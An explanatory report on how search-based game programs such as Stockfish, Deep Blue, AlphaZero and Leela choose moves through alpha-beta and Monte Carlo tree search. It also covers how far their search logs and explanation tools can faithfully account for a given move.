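# Understanding the moves of search-based game programs

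## How a game program chooses a move, and what it means to understand one

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Similar programs play Go, shogi (Japanese chess), draughts, Othello and Hex. Most strong programs combine search with evaluation. They work through possible continuations from the position on the board, score the positions they reach, and play the move whose continuations score best. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, usually wins the engine championships. Its developers say it plays better than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

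An engine outputs only a move, a number and a line of further moves, which strong players often find hard to interpret. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) reports that Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview that humans can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

### The game tree

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, set out the design that engines still follow. He reasoned that because chess has no element of chance and both players can see everything that has happened, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play correctly. Game theory had already established this result.

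The possible games from a position form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move branches to a new position until checkmate or a draw ends the line. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. A machine that followed every branch to its end could work backward from the results and play perfectly.

No machine has time to search every line of play to the end of a chess game. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 ways to play one move for each side and about 10¹²⁰ ways to play a game of 40 moves. He wrote that at one line per microsecond the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶. Faster hardware makes little difference. On the best machines Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, some 500 times the rate Shannon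 imagined, but this lowers the exponent by less than three. Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but dropped the idea because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

In some games, a program can tell who is winning without searching ahead. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation with binary numbers shows whether the player to move is winning. Shannon used f(P) to denote a function that gives the true result of a position P: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A program with such a function needs to look only one ply ahead. Nobody knows a simple exact f(P) for chess, and Shannon doubted that one existed, so he proposed an approximate one that the program would apply after looking some way ahead.

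### Evaluation and minimax

The approximate function is the evaluation function: the part of an engine that scores a position without searching further. Shannon's illustration gives each side a number of points and takes the difference:

f(P) = White's points − Black's points

A side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, 1 for a pawn and 200 for the king. It loses 0.5 for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and gains 0.1 for each legal move it has. The 200 for the king outweighs everything else on the board, so it represents checkmate. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates.

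A formula like this goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for one ply. Shannon therefore wanted the program to play out captures and checks until the position was quiet before evaluating it. This is one reason a program needs search even when it has a decent evaluation function. The other is that the function is only a set of generalizations, each of which fails in some positions.

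Minimax is the rule for choosing a move at the root from the scores at the ends of the lines. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to evaluate. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each white move is worth the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's example these minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Minimax ignores the much higher score that another move might lead to if Black blundered. A deeper search repeats the procedure, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's. The line in which both sides always make their best choice is called the principal variation, and engines display it next to the chosen move. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which reaches the same result as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect the choice. It also uses riskier shortcuts.

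Engines usually state the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The score normally comes from the search, so it describes the position at the end of the principal variation more than the one on the board. It also no longer corresponds closely to pawns. According to the Stockfish FAQ, evaluation by a neural network depends much less on material, so the developers tied the scale to results. A score of +1.00 now means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. The meaning of +1 depends on the conversion, however. The chess website Lichess uses a different one, which Cui and colleagues adopt, and under it 100 centipawns correspond to about a 59 percent chance of winning.

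### Hand-tuned and learned evaluation

For decades, evaluation functions were based directly on Shannon's formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one Stockfish used in 2016. It was a weighted sum of a long list of features written by the programmers, including material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares. People and automatic tuning together set the weights. In a hand-tuned evaluation like this, each term has a name, and a person can read off how much it contributed.

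A learned evaluation is a neural network. Training sets its weights, and nobody chooses or names the quantities it computes between input and output. Stockfish dropped its hand-tuned evaluation altogether with version 16.1 in 2024. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

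Leela is an open-source project modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced. AlphaZero's network takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy output p assigns a probability to each move. The value output v estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. A value of 0 can mean either a dead draw or a position that either side may win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have distinguished these cases by giving separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss (Leela Chess Zero, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020).

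AlphaZero searches at two different times, and the difference matters for any explanation of its moves. During training the program plays against itself, and it picks each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree by repeated simulations and usually plays the most visited move. After a game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a term that keeps the weights small. Here z is the game's actual result and π is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at. The value output moves toward what happened, and the policy output toward what the search preferred. Because search improves on the bare network, the new games are slightly better than those the network has already learned from, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) points out, and the cycle repeats. Self-play training ends there. In a match the weights stay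 fixed, and the program searches afresh from the position on the board. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second in chess, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time.

How much search during play adds depends on the network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network reached 1,658 Elo (a rating scale on which a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 75 percent) playing straight from its policy output, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Yet BT4, one of Leela's networks, plays at grandmaster level from its policy output alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). When BT4 plays this way, there is no search tree to inspect, but its policy output still carries the effect of all the searches that shaped it in training. The strongest programs still use both policy output and search. *Chessformer*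 (2026) describes a network design that added over 100 Elo to Leela, and versions of Leela with this design beat Stockfish in elite tournaments.

### Four meanings of understanding a move

People who ask to understand an engine's move may want different things. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He separated transparency, or how a model works, from explanations after the fact, which may be informative without revealing the mechanism. For game moves, it helps to distinguish four kinds of understanding.

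Understanding a game program's move can mean four things. The first is knowing the algorithm, including minimax, the evaluation function and the training procedure. This knowledge is the same for every move the program makes. The second is reconstructing the steps behind a particular move by finding out which positions the program reached, what scores it gave them and where the chosen move began to score better than the alternatives. The third is stating a reason that a player can apply in other positions, such as "this pawn takes squares away from the king". The fourth is predicting the engine's move without running the engine.

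Being able to predict a program's moves does not follow automatically from the other three, as Shannon had already noticed. He observed that the designer of a chess program can in principle calculate its move in any position, and so can "in a sense" play as well as the machine. In practice the calculation takes far too long, so even a designer who knows the algorithm completely cannot say what the program will do next.

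The shortest possible checkmate is 1. f3 e5 2. g4 Qh4. White's pawn moves have opened the diagonal from h4 to the king on e1, and White cannot capture the queen, block the check or move the king to safety. A club player who has never heard of minimax will predict Black's last move and can check by hand that it wins, but learns nothing about how the program works or which other moves it examined. The sequence is also of little use outside this opening. Longer mates are similar but take more work to check. A mate in five spans nine plies, five by the attacker and four by the defender, and a patient reader can confirm that each defence fails. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) leaves forced mates out of its tests on the ground that the mating line is already the explanation.

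Another example is a choice between two quiet pawn moves in a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Anand. Anand, playing Black, pushed a pawn to d4, while Stockfish rates a pawn move to c4 higher. A Stockfish programmer knows the algorithm exactly and could record every position the search visited. At millions of positions per second, the record would be enormous, but it would contain only moves and scores. It would not explain what the move to c4 achieves, so the programmer would still have no advice to give a student.

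Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advances its h-pawn to h6 against a king that has castled kingside, where the pawn restricts the king's movement. Players can try this in their own games, and can even guess when AlphaZero will do it, without seeing its code or search tree. But watching the games can't show whether AlphaZero scored the move higher because it restricts the king.

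### Faithful and useful explanations

That further question concerns whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the move. A useful explanation helps a person judge or play other positions, whether or not it is faithful. The record of Stockfish's search is faithful but useless to most players. The advice about the h-pawn is useful, but we don't know whether it is faithful.

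The word "faithfulness" comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their success in using it can show that it is faithful. In their invented example, a system highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

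How plausible an explanation seems is also a poor guide to how useful it is. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output on text and tables. Only two clearly helped, each in limited conditions, and users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. The study did not involve games, but its result is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks chess players only whether they liked a comment.

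Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. For example, the principal variation from a minimax search is the line that produced the score, but it omits every rejected branch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness in language models as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and indirect tests can disagree. Claims about a game program's search are easier to check, because a programmer can log the search node by node and compare the claim with the log. There is no such plain record for checking a claim about why a neural network gave a position a certain value, even though every number inside the network can be inspected.

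Authors do not always use the terms this way. Cui and colleagues call a description of an engine's strategy "faithful" if a player who reads it can find the engine's moves, which in this report's terms is a kind of usefulness. Press and Golubev state that their score measures whether an idea carries over to new positions, not whether it agrees with the engine's internal reasoning. Both groups are trying to close a gap that Cui and colleagues describe between search trees, which are accurate but too cumbersome for a person to read, and concepts such as "king safety", which are easy to read but do not specify which move to make.

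## Tracing a move chosen by alpha-beta search

The log of an alpha-beta search shows exactly how the engine chose its move. It is much less useful to a player who wants to know what was wrong with a different move, because alpha-beta saves most of its time by dropping a move as soon as it proves no better than the best one found so far, without working out how much worse it is.

### One depth after another

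An engine searches the position to a depth of one ply, then starts again from the root to search two plies, then three, until its time runs out. This procedure, called iterative deepening, repeats some work, but the early passes take little time and the engine always has a move ready. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the developers' measurements, reports that from the starting position Stockfish 17 visits 3,634 positions to complete depth 10 and 631,058 to complete depth 20.

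After each pass the engine displays its score and principal variation, and this record is often the best place to start a trace. Suppose the engine preferred move A up to depth 17 and move C from depth 18. The extra ply changed the comparison, and the two variations may show how. Perhaps a reply to A that looked harmless turns out to win a pawn. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 could go past its normal thinking time if the score of its best move had dropped by 15 points or more since the previous pass.

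Each pass also helps order the moves for the next one, which starts with the best move found so far. Elsewhere in the tree, engines order moves by rules of thumb. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the other moves, most central first. Stockfish keeps statistics on which moves have worked well in other branches and tries those early.

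### Bounds in place of scores

The order matters because the search keeps two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score one side can already guarantee itself, and beta is the most the other side already has to allow it. The search abandons a position whose score falls outside these limits, because one of the players would have avoided it.

A small tree shows the effect. White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the scores are in centipawns from White's point of view.

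| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | What the search establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | A is worth 30 |
| B | 20 | not examined | B is worth at most 20 |
| C | 40 | 60 | C is worth 40 |

Black would answer A with the reply worth 30, so A guarantees White 30, which becomes alpha. Black's first reply to B would leave White with 20. The second reply could not raise B's value, so the search skips it. C is worth 40, so the engine plays it.

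Full minimax would also have chosen C at 40, but it would have scored B exactly. Black's second reply to B might be worth 19 or might win White's queen. The engine's search does not establish whether B is slightly inferior or a blunder, because B scores below A either way.

The order in which the engine searches the moves also affects what it establishes about them. If it had started with C, alpha would have been 40 before it searched the other moves, and one reply would have been enough to reject each of them. The search would have evaluated four positions instead of five, and A too would have had only a bound. The savings can be much greater in larger trees. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of four plies, minimax evaluates 810,000 final positions, while alpha-beta evaluates 1,799 with perfect ordering and all 810,000 with the worst possible ordering.

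Modern engines keep even less information about rejected moves. The Stockfish source code from 2025 tests most moves after the first with alpha and beta only one unit apart. This test shows whether a move beats the best one so far, but not by how much it falls short. Only a move that passes gets a proper score. At the root, the program then sets the scores of all the other moves to minus infinity. This does no harm because the program needs only the best move and the old order of the rest.

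Even the best move sometimes has only a bound on its score. At greater depths, Stockfish starts each pass with a narrow window around a score estimated from earlier passes. If the result falls outside the window, the engine widens it and searches again. A user who stops the analysis before the new search finishes may see a score marked as a lower or upper bound.

So for most rejected moves, the engine has neither a score nor a reason that a player would recognize. The closest thing to a reason is the reply that brought B down to 20, which refutes B only in the sense that it makes B worse than A. The engine normally stores this reply but does not display it.

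### Results from other branches

The engine stores what it finds about a position in the transposition table, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Each entry records a score, whether that score is exact or a bound, the depth of the search behind it, and the best move. When the search meets the position again, it can reuse the result if the earlier search was deep enough.

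The number that decided a comparison in one branch may come from a different branch, an earlier pass or the engine's previous turn. If it came from an earlier pass or turn, a log that covers only the final pass would show the number without the search that produced it.

A stored score can also be wrong for the new branch because two identical positions may have different histories. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish therefore stops using stored scores to cut branches short once 90 plies have passed without either. This is a "partial workaround", according to a comment in the code.

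### The end of a line

When the main search reaches its full depth, the engine starts a quiescence search instead of evaluating the position immediately because, as Shannon pointed out, the position may be in the middle of an exchange. The quiescence search looks mainly at captures and, when the king is in check, at ways out of the check. At each turn, a player who is not in check may also decline to capture and accept the position's current evaluation.

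Quiescence search reduces but does not remove the horizon effect, an error that arises because a search stops at a certain depth and ignores whatever happens later. Suppose Black can trap White's bishop and capture it on the eighth ply. An eight-ply search finds the loss. But if White first attacks Black's queen with a pawn, Black has to spend a move saving the queen, which delays the capture until the tenth ply. The search now ends with the bishop trapped but still on the board. It is White's turn, so the quiescence search can accept the evaluation without examining Black's capture. The pawn move therefore seems to save the bishop, although it only postpones the loss and may also weaken White's position.

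This effect makes an engine play moves that only look purposeful, so an explanation such as "White attacks the queen to gain time for the bishop" would sound plausible but be false.

### Searching some lines further

Extensions counter the horizon effect by adding plies to lines that seem critical. Stockfish mostly extends moves that are much better than all the alternatives. To test this, it sets aside the best move from an earlier search and searches the others to about half the depth. If none of them comes within a certain margin of the best move's score, Stockfish searches that move one to three plies deeper than usual.

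Deep Blue had a more elaborate system, which its designers called "dual credit with delayed extensions". Campbell and colleagues wanted the machine to follow forcing lines as far as strong players do. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who clearly searched deeper. The obvious remedy, adding two plies every time a threat leaves only one good reply, in practice almost always produces a search that never ends, because one threat leads to another.

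Deep Blue instead gave such moves credit, in quarters of a ply, and extended the search only when enough had built up. A move earned credit if it was clearly better than the alternatives, and less if it was one of two or three good moves. A move that was the only legal one could earn two full plies. The machine also tested for threats by letting one side pass. If that side then quickly lost something, the opponent must have been threatening it.

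Each side had its own account, with a limit of 2. Suppose each of Black's forced moves adds 0.75 to Black's account. The first two don't extend the search, but the third brings the total to 2.25. The program rounds the excess of 0.25 up to one ply, searches this line one ply deeper, and subtracts 1 from both accounts, though never below zero. Subtracting from both kept extensions under control in the principal variation, where both players may have a long series of forced moves.

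Campbell and colleagues published the resulting depths for the position before White's 37th move in game 2 of the 1997 match, the game whose moves Kasparov later disputed. They measured these depths after the match on Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of Deep Blue.

| Pass | Minimum depth in software (plies) | Maximum depth in software (plies) | Estimated maximum including the chips (plies) |
|---|---|---|---|
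| 6 | 2 | 5 | 11–21 |
| 8 | 4 | 11 | 17–27 |
| 10 | 6 | 17 | 23–33 |
| 12 | 8 | 23 | 29–39 |

The software searched the part of the tree near the root and handed the positions it reached to special chips, whose search method was largely fixed. The last column is an estimate because the team could not directly measure how deep the chips searched. The team simulated the chips' search instead and found that it typically added 6 to 16 plies. Switching methods between software and chips could cause horizon effects.

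On pass 12, then, some lines ended after about a dozen plies while others may have run to nearly 40. This position contained forcing lines, but the team found almost the same depths, 30 to 40 plies on pass 12, in a position from game 5 that would not normally count as tactical. A person could not have guessed from the board which lines the machine would follow that far.

### Cutting other lines short

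The selective search reduced the depth Deep Blue could reach across the whole tree by about two plies, but a three-minute search still covered every line to an average of 12.2 plies. The designers wanted this full coverage to guard against simple errors, and they left out pruning methods they did not yet trust. Stockfish lacks this safeguard and relies heavily on shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta itself, can change which move it chooses.

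Late move reductions are one of these shortcuts. If the ordering is good, a move far down the list is probably bad, so the engine searches it to a smaller depth first. Only if it unexpectedly beats alpha does the engine search it again more deeply. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference for engine programmers, the method became popular in 2005 through two open-source engines, Fruit and Glaurung. Stockfish descends from Glaurung. In its 2025 code, the reduction for the nth move at depth d starts from roughly

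0.52 × ln(d) × ln(n) + 1.06 plies

and a series of adjustments follows, many of them based on how the move has done elsewhere. For the 20th move at depth 20 the formula gives 5.7 plies. If the point of that move appears only at the end of a long line, the engine may reject it without getting there.

Null-move pruning relies on a different guess, that the best move is at least as good as passing. The engine lets the side to move pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the score is still above beta, the engine abandons the branch. At depth 18, Stockfish reduces this search by at least 11 plies. The guess fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse and passing would be better. Zugzwang is common in pawn endings, so Stockfish does not use null-move pruning when the side to move has only its king and pawns.

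At depths of 16 or more, Stockfish also checks the guess by searching the position again to the reduced depth, without the pass. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) proposed a different check. When the pass suggests a cutoff, the program continues searching the branch at reduced depth instead of abandoning it.

These shortcuts make "depth" a poor description of what the engine has examined. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each ply. The same depth can also require very different amounts of search in different versions. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position.

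According to the FAQ, this is why Stockfish misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. It may also miss long ones. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, a post on a programmers' forum, Uski gave three versions ten seconds each on 600 positions with very long forced mates. Stockfish 11 found 288, Stockfish 18 found 268, and Stockfish 19, the strongest of the three, found 243. This was one user's test, and he did not establish a cause. Still, if a move is missing from an engine's output, that is only weak evidence that the engine examined it and found a flaw.

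### Recovering what the search left out

A user can ask for several principal variations. Stockfish then finds the best move, sets it aside, searches the root again for the best remaining move, and so on. In the small tree, three lines would show C at 40, A at 30 and an exact score for B. This is the quickest way to learn whether the chosen move was the only good one or only slightly better than several others.

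Searching for extra lines takes time away from the best one. In games at a fixed time limit, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo when it had to produce two lines and 235 with five. At a fixed depth of 18, with no time limit, producing five lines gained it 64 Elo. An analysis with several lines is therefore a different search from the one that chose the move in the game, and it may favour another move unless the user gives it more time.

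To examine one move, the user can force the engine to consider only that move, or play it on the board and let the engine reply. This gives a proper score and a line that shows what is wrong with the move, but the line may not show why the engine rejected it. Suppose Black's second reply to B wins a piece, so that B is really worth −300. A forced search finds and displays that reply. The original search never reached it, because it dropped B after the first reply, which left White only 10 centipawns worse off than A. The forced search also examines B more thoroughly than the original did, because late move reductions do not apply when there is only one move to search. The new line is therefore the better answer for a student but a false account of the engine's decision.

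The third method is to play through the principal variation to its final position, where the score came from. The advantage, such as an extra pawn or an exposed king, is often easier to see there. If the user runs the engine again from that position and the score drops sharply, the original search probably stopped just before something important, as in the example of the trapped bishop.

A smaller difference may mean nothing, because Stockfish can give the same position a different evaluation in a new search. During a search, it corrects its network's evaluations by the errors it has found in positions with similar features, such as the same pawn structure. It also adjusts them according to how well the root position seems to be going. The displayed line may also include moves that the search never examined. Since version 17, when Stockfish finds a win in an endgame table (a computed list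 of the result and best moves for every position with a few pieces), it uses the table to continue the line to checkmate.

### Checking a step and surveying the whole

During the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in searches longer than a minute. At that rate, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. A person looking at one position per second would need more than 700 years to get through them. Stockfish 18 on the best hardware is about four times as fast as Deep Blue was.

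Running the search again does not always produce the same tree. Deep Blue divided the work among hundreds of processors, and small differences in timing changed which processor did which part, so the tree could differ even for the same position. Stockfish's search can vary in the same way when several threads share one transposition table. A complete trace requires either a log made during the original search or a search run on a single thread, starting with an empty table and stopping after a fixed number of positions.

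With such a log, anyone can check any step. For example, the engine dropped B because one reply held it to a score of 20, and White could already count on 30. Some steps are not based on chess. When a later move ties with the best one near the end of a line, Stockfish may switch to it if the number of positions visited so far is divisible by 16.

Checking the whole decision is much harder, even if the reader ignores most of the log. To confirm only that C is worth at least 40 at a depth of 12 plies, a reader needs one good move for White at each turn but an answer to every move by Black. If Black has 30 moves at each of six turns, that makes 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. By contrast, a forced mate in five has only 16 lines to check if White's checks leave the defender two replies at each of four turns.

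## Tracing a move chosen by Monte Carlo tree search

An alpha-beta search gives only a bound on the value of most moves it rejects. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and Leela use, keeps a prior probability from the network, a visit count and an average value for every move it has tried. A reader can use these numbers to work out why the program preferred one move to another, but not why the network gave a move that prior or a position that value.

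### One simulation

The search builds its tree one position at a time, and each addition is called a simulation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the version in Leela, which follows AlphaZero closely. A simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest score under the rule given below. It does the same in the next position, and continues until it reaches one that the network has not evaluated.
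2. **Expansion.** The program adds this position to the tree, and the network's policy output gives each legal move a prior probability.
3. **Evaluation.** The network's value output estimates the result of the game from this position. Leela uses the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result.
4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path to the root. At each move it adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the average. The sign changes at every ply, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

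Suppose the new position is worth +0.4 to White. The program then includes +0.4 in the average for each white move on the path and −0.4 in the average for each black move, and the next simulation starts from the updated numbers. Older programs had no value network, so they played the game out from the new position with random or very quickly chosen moves and used the result to update the averages.

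### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far for the player to move, P is its prior probability from the network, and n is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves that have a high prior probability but few visits so far, and shrinks as n grows. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that language models have written competitive alternatives to this rule.

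Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position and c is 1.5. Three of the legal moves look like this:

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0.40 (default) | 0.015 | 0.42 |

The other 39 visits went to moves that now score lower. The search selects B next because its one visit returned a good value, 0.55, although the network gave it a prior of only 2 percent. If the next two visits to B also return 0.55, its score drops to about 0.63 and the search goes back to A.

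The search has never tried move C, so C has no average and the program uses a default value instead. In this example the default is 0.40, and C remains untried.

### How a low prior hides a good move

C might be the best move on the board, but its score rises by only 0.0015 × √N, where N is the number of visits to the position. If the best of the other moves settles at a value of 0.55, C's score has to rise by 0.15 to match it, which takes 10,000 visits.

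At the root this wait is short, about an eighth of a second for AlphaZero. But the same rule applies throughout the tree, and most positions far from the root get only a few visits. If the reply that refutes a line is six plies down and has a prior of 0.001, the search may never try it. Every average between that position and the root is then too favourable to the side that the reply would have beaten.

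Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search it takes to correct a misleading prior. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the policy output of a Leela network ranks a wrong move first, although an earlier layer had ranked the solution first. With its normal settings, the engine chose the right first move in 54 percent of the puzzles when it searched 8 positions, 92 percent when it searched 128, and 99 percent when it searched 2,048. In 71 puzzles it failed at every search size they tried.

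These priors were misleading but not tiny, with a median of 0.16 for the solution, so the experiment is little evidence about moves like C. The search can also miss a good move because the network undervalues the resulting position. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the searches with the settings Leela uses in training, the search missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the solution as losing, and the search soon switched to other moves.

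### Why the program plays the most visited move

When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits at the root. In the example that is A, although B has the higher average. B's average is based on one evaluation by the network, which may be wrong, while A's is based on 60. The search keeps visiting a move whose average stays high, so if B is better, B will end up with more visits than A in a longer search.

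The most-visited move may not have the highest estimated chance of winning, even after a long search. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a game played on nine small boards. After 24,465 simulations, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.04 percent chance of winning. Another move's estimate was 0.02 points higher, but that move had fewer visits.

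Visits also reflect the prior, however, so the most visited move is not necessarily the best according to the search. A may have 60 visits largely because the network gave it a high prior at the start.

The count is also slow to reflect a newly discovered losing line. Suppose the next simulation finds a reply to A that loses the game for White, with a value of −1. A's average falls only from 0.50 to 0.475, whereas minimax would lower A's value to −1 at once. Later simulations will follow the losing reply more often and lower the average further, but if the search stopped now, a program that always chose the most-visited move would still play A.

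### What the two searches leave on record

| | Alpha-beta search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected move at the root | Usually a bound | Prior, visit count and average value |
| Source of a move's value | One position at the end of one line | Average over all positions reached through the move |
| One badly wrong evaluation | Can decide the choice | Matters little once the move has many visits |
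| Move the search barely examined | Hard to tell from one it refuted | Shows up as a low visit count |

Silver and colleagues suggest that the third row may explain why AlphaZero could rely on a neural network whose evaluations are sometimes far off. Averaging evaluations tends to cancel their errors, while minimax passes the largest errors up to the root.

Averaging makes a move harder to trace. In alpha-beta search, a user can play through the principal variation to the position that produced the score, but in Monte Carlo tree search no single position produces it. The most visited line shows where the search did most of its work, but the value of its first move also includes the results of every side branch.

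Monte Carlo tree search at least builds a smaller tree. At 80,000 positions per second, AlphaZero covers up to 4.8 million positions in a one-minute search. A person looking at one position per second would need about eight weeks to go through them. The searches that produced AlphaZero's training games used only 800 simulations per move, and the same person could go through one of these searches in about 13 minutes. With a complete log, they could also recompute the selection rule at every step.

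### A network trained on its own searches

The prior comes from earlier searches, because self-play trains the policy output to match the share of visits each move received. If 60 of 100 visits went to A, the target for A is 0.60. The improved network then guides the next searches. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way.

Two features of training counteract low priors. The program adds random noise to the priors at the root, which gives unlikely moves a better chance of being tried. It also picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so it sometimes plays a move other than the one the search visited most. Such a move is partly due to chance, which matters when studying training games for AlphaZero's ideas. Leela's training settings, unlike its match settings, also give every untried move at the root the value of a certain win, so in practice the search tries each one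 at least once.

Because of this loop, the search and the network explain each other only in part. The search visited A often because A had a prior of 0.60. A had that prior because searches in similar training positions had visited similar moves, and those searches relied on the priors and values of an earlier network. The chain goes back through millions of games to random weights, but the log of a match game contains only the last step. Sandmann and colleagues also point out that the network can learn only from what the prior lets the search find.

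The network's policy output is not a reliable summary of the search either. On the 8,648 puzzles, a search with the training settings gave the solution 93 percent of its visits on average, while the policy output gave it a median probability of 16 percent. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalize from others. A low policy probability is therefore weak evidence that a search would reject the move.

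### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished professional players. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Unlike AlphaZero's, AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict the moves of human experts, so its priors estimated how likely a person was to play each move. Press and Golubev note that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a person playing move 37 at one in 10,000.

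From this number, the team could tell that AlphaGo's preference for the move must have come from the values that the search backed up, not from the move's resemblance to expert play. The visit counts and average values could show how far the move led the alternatives, and the most visited line could show the continuation AlphaGo predicted. But a Go player could not learn from these records what the move achieves in terms that would be useful elsewhere. In AlphaZero, the same low prior would have meant that searches in training had seldom favoured such moves.

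*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, asks whether the search might have missed the move. Its author found nothing in DeepMind's paper to suggest that AlphaGo evaluates every legal move at least once. With the numbers used for move C above, the search would make a million visits before trying a move with a prior of 0.0001. AlphaGo's settings were different, so this is not an estimate for the actual game, but it shows that a search could plausibly miss a move with a low prior. AlphaGo also evaluated positions partly by playing them out with a fast policy, and the post asks whether different playouts could have led to a different verdict.

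### Programs that explain the tree

Several groups have built programs that turn the numbers in the tree into sentences. Kowalski and colleagues did this for Ludii, a system that contains over 1,400 games. Their program has only the rules of each game to work from, so it explains moves through statistics. Some of these come from additions to the search, such as a record of which positions are proven wins or losses. In a game of Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, the program reports that the chosen move "leads to a proven win in 2 turns", an informative claim that a player can check.

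An example from Gomoku (five in a row) is much less convincing. The program reports that 89 of the 221 available moves are "highly likely" wins, but also that its position is balanced. These claims conflict, because a single winning move would make the position a win. With 4,671 simulations spread over 221 moves, many of the estimates probably rest on one or two playouts. The explanation accurately reflects the numbers in the tree but is misleading about the game. Kowalski and colleagues did not test their explanations on players.

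An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, let people ask questions about the tree. Their program assigns passengers to minibuses. A user might ask whether a passenger will arrive on time, and the system translates this into a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about possible futures:

AG (estimated time ≤ requested time + allowance)

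"A" means on every branch, and "G" means at every later step. The system checks the formula against the tree and reports, for instance, that the passenger is late in about 10 percent of cases, by 23 minutes on average. It can also explain why the program did not choose another vehicle. If the search hardly explored that option, the system first runs more simulations of it. The answer then draws on evidence that the program did not have when it chose, as with a forced search in alpha-beta.

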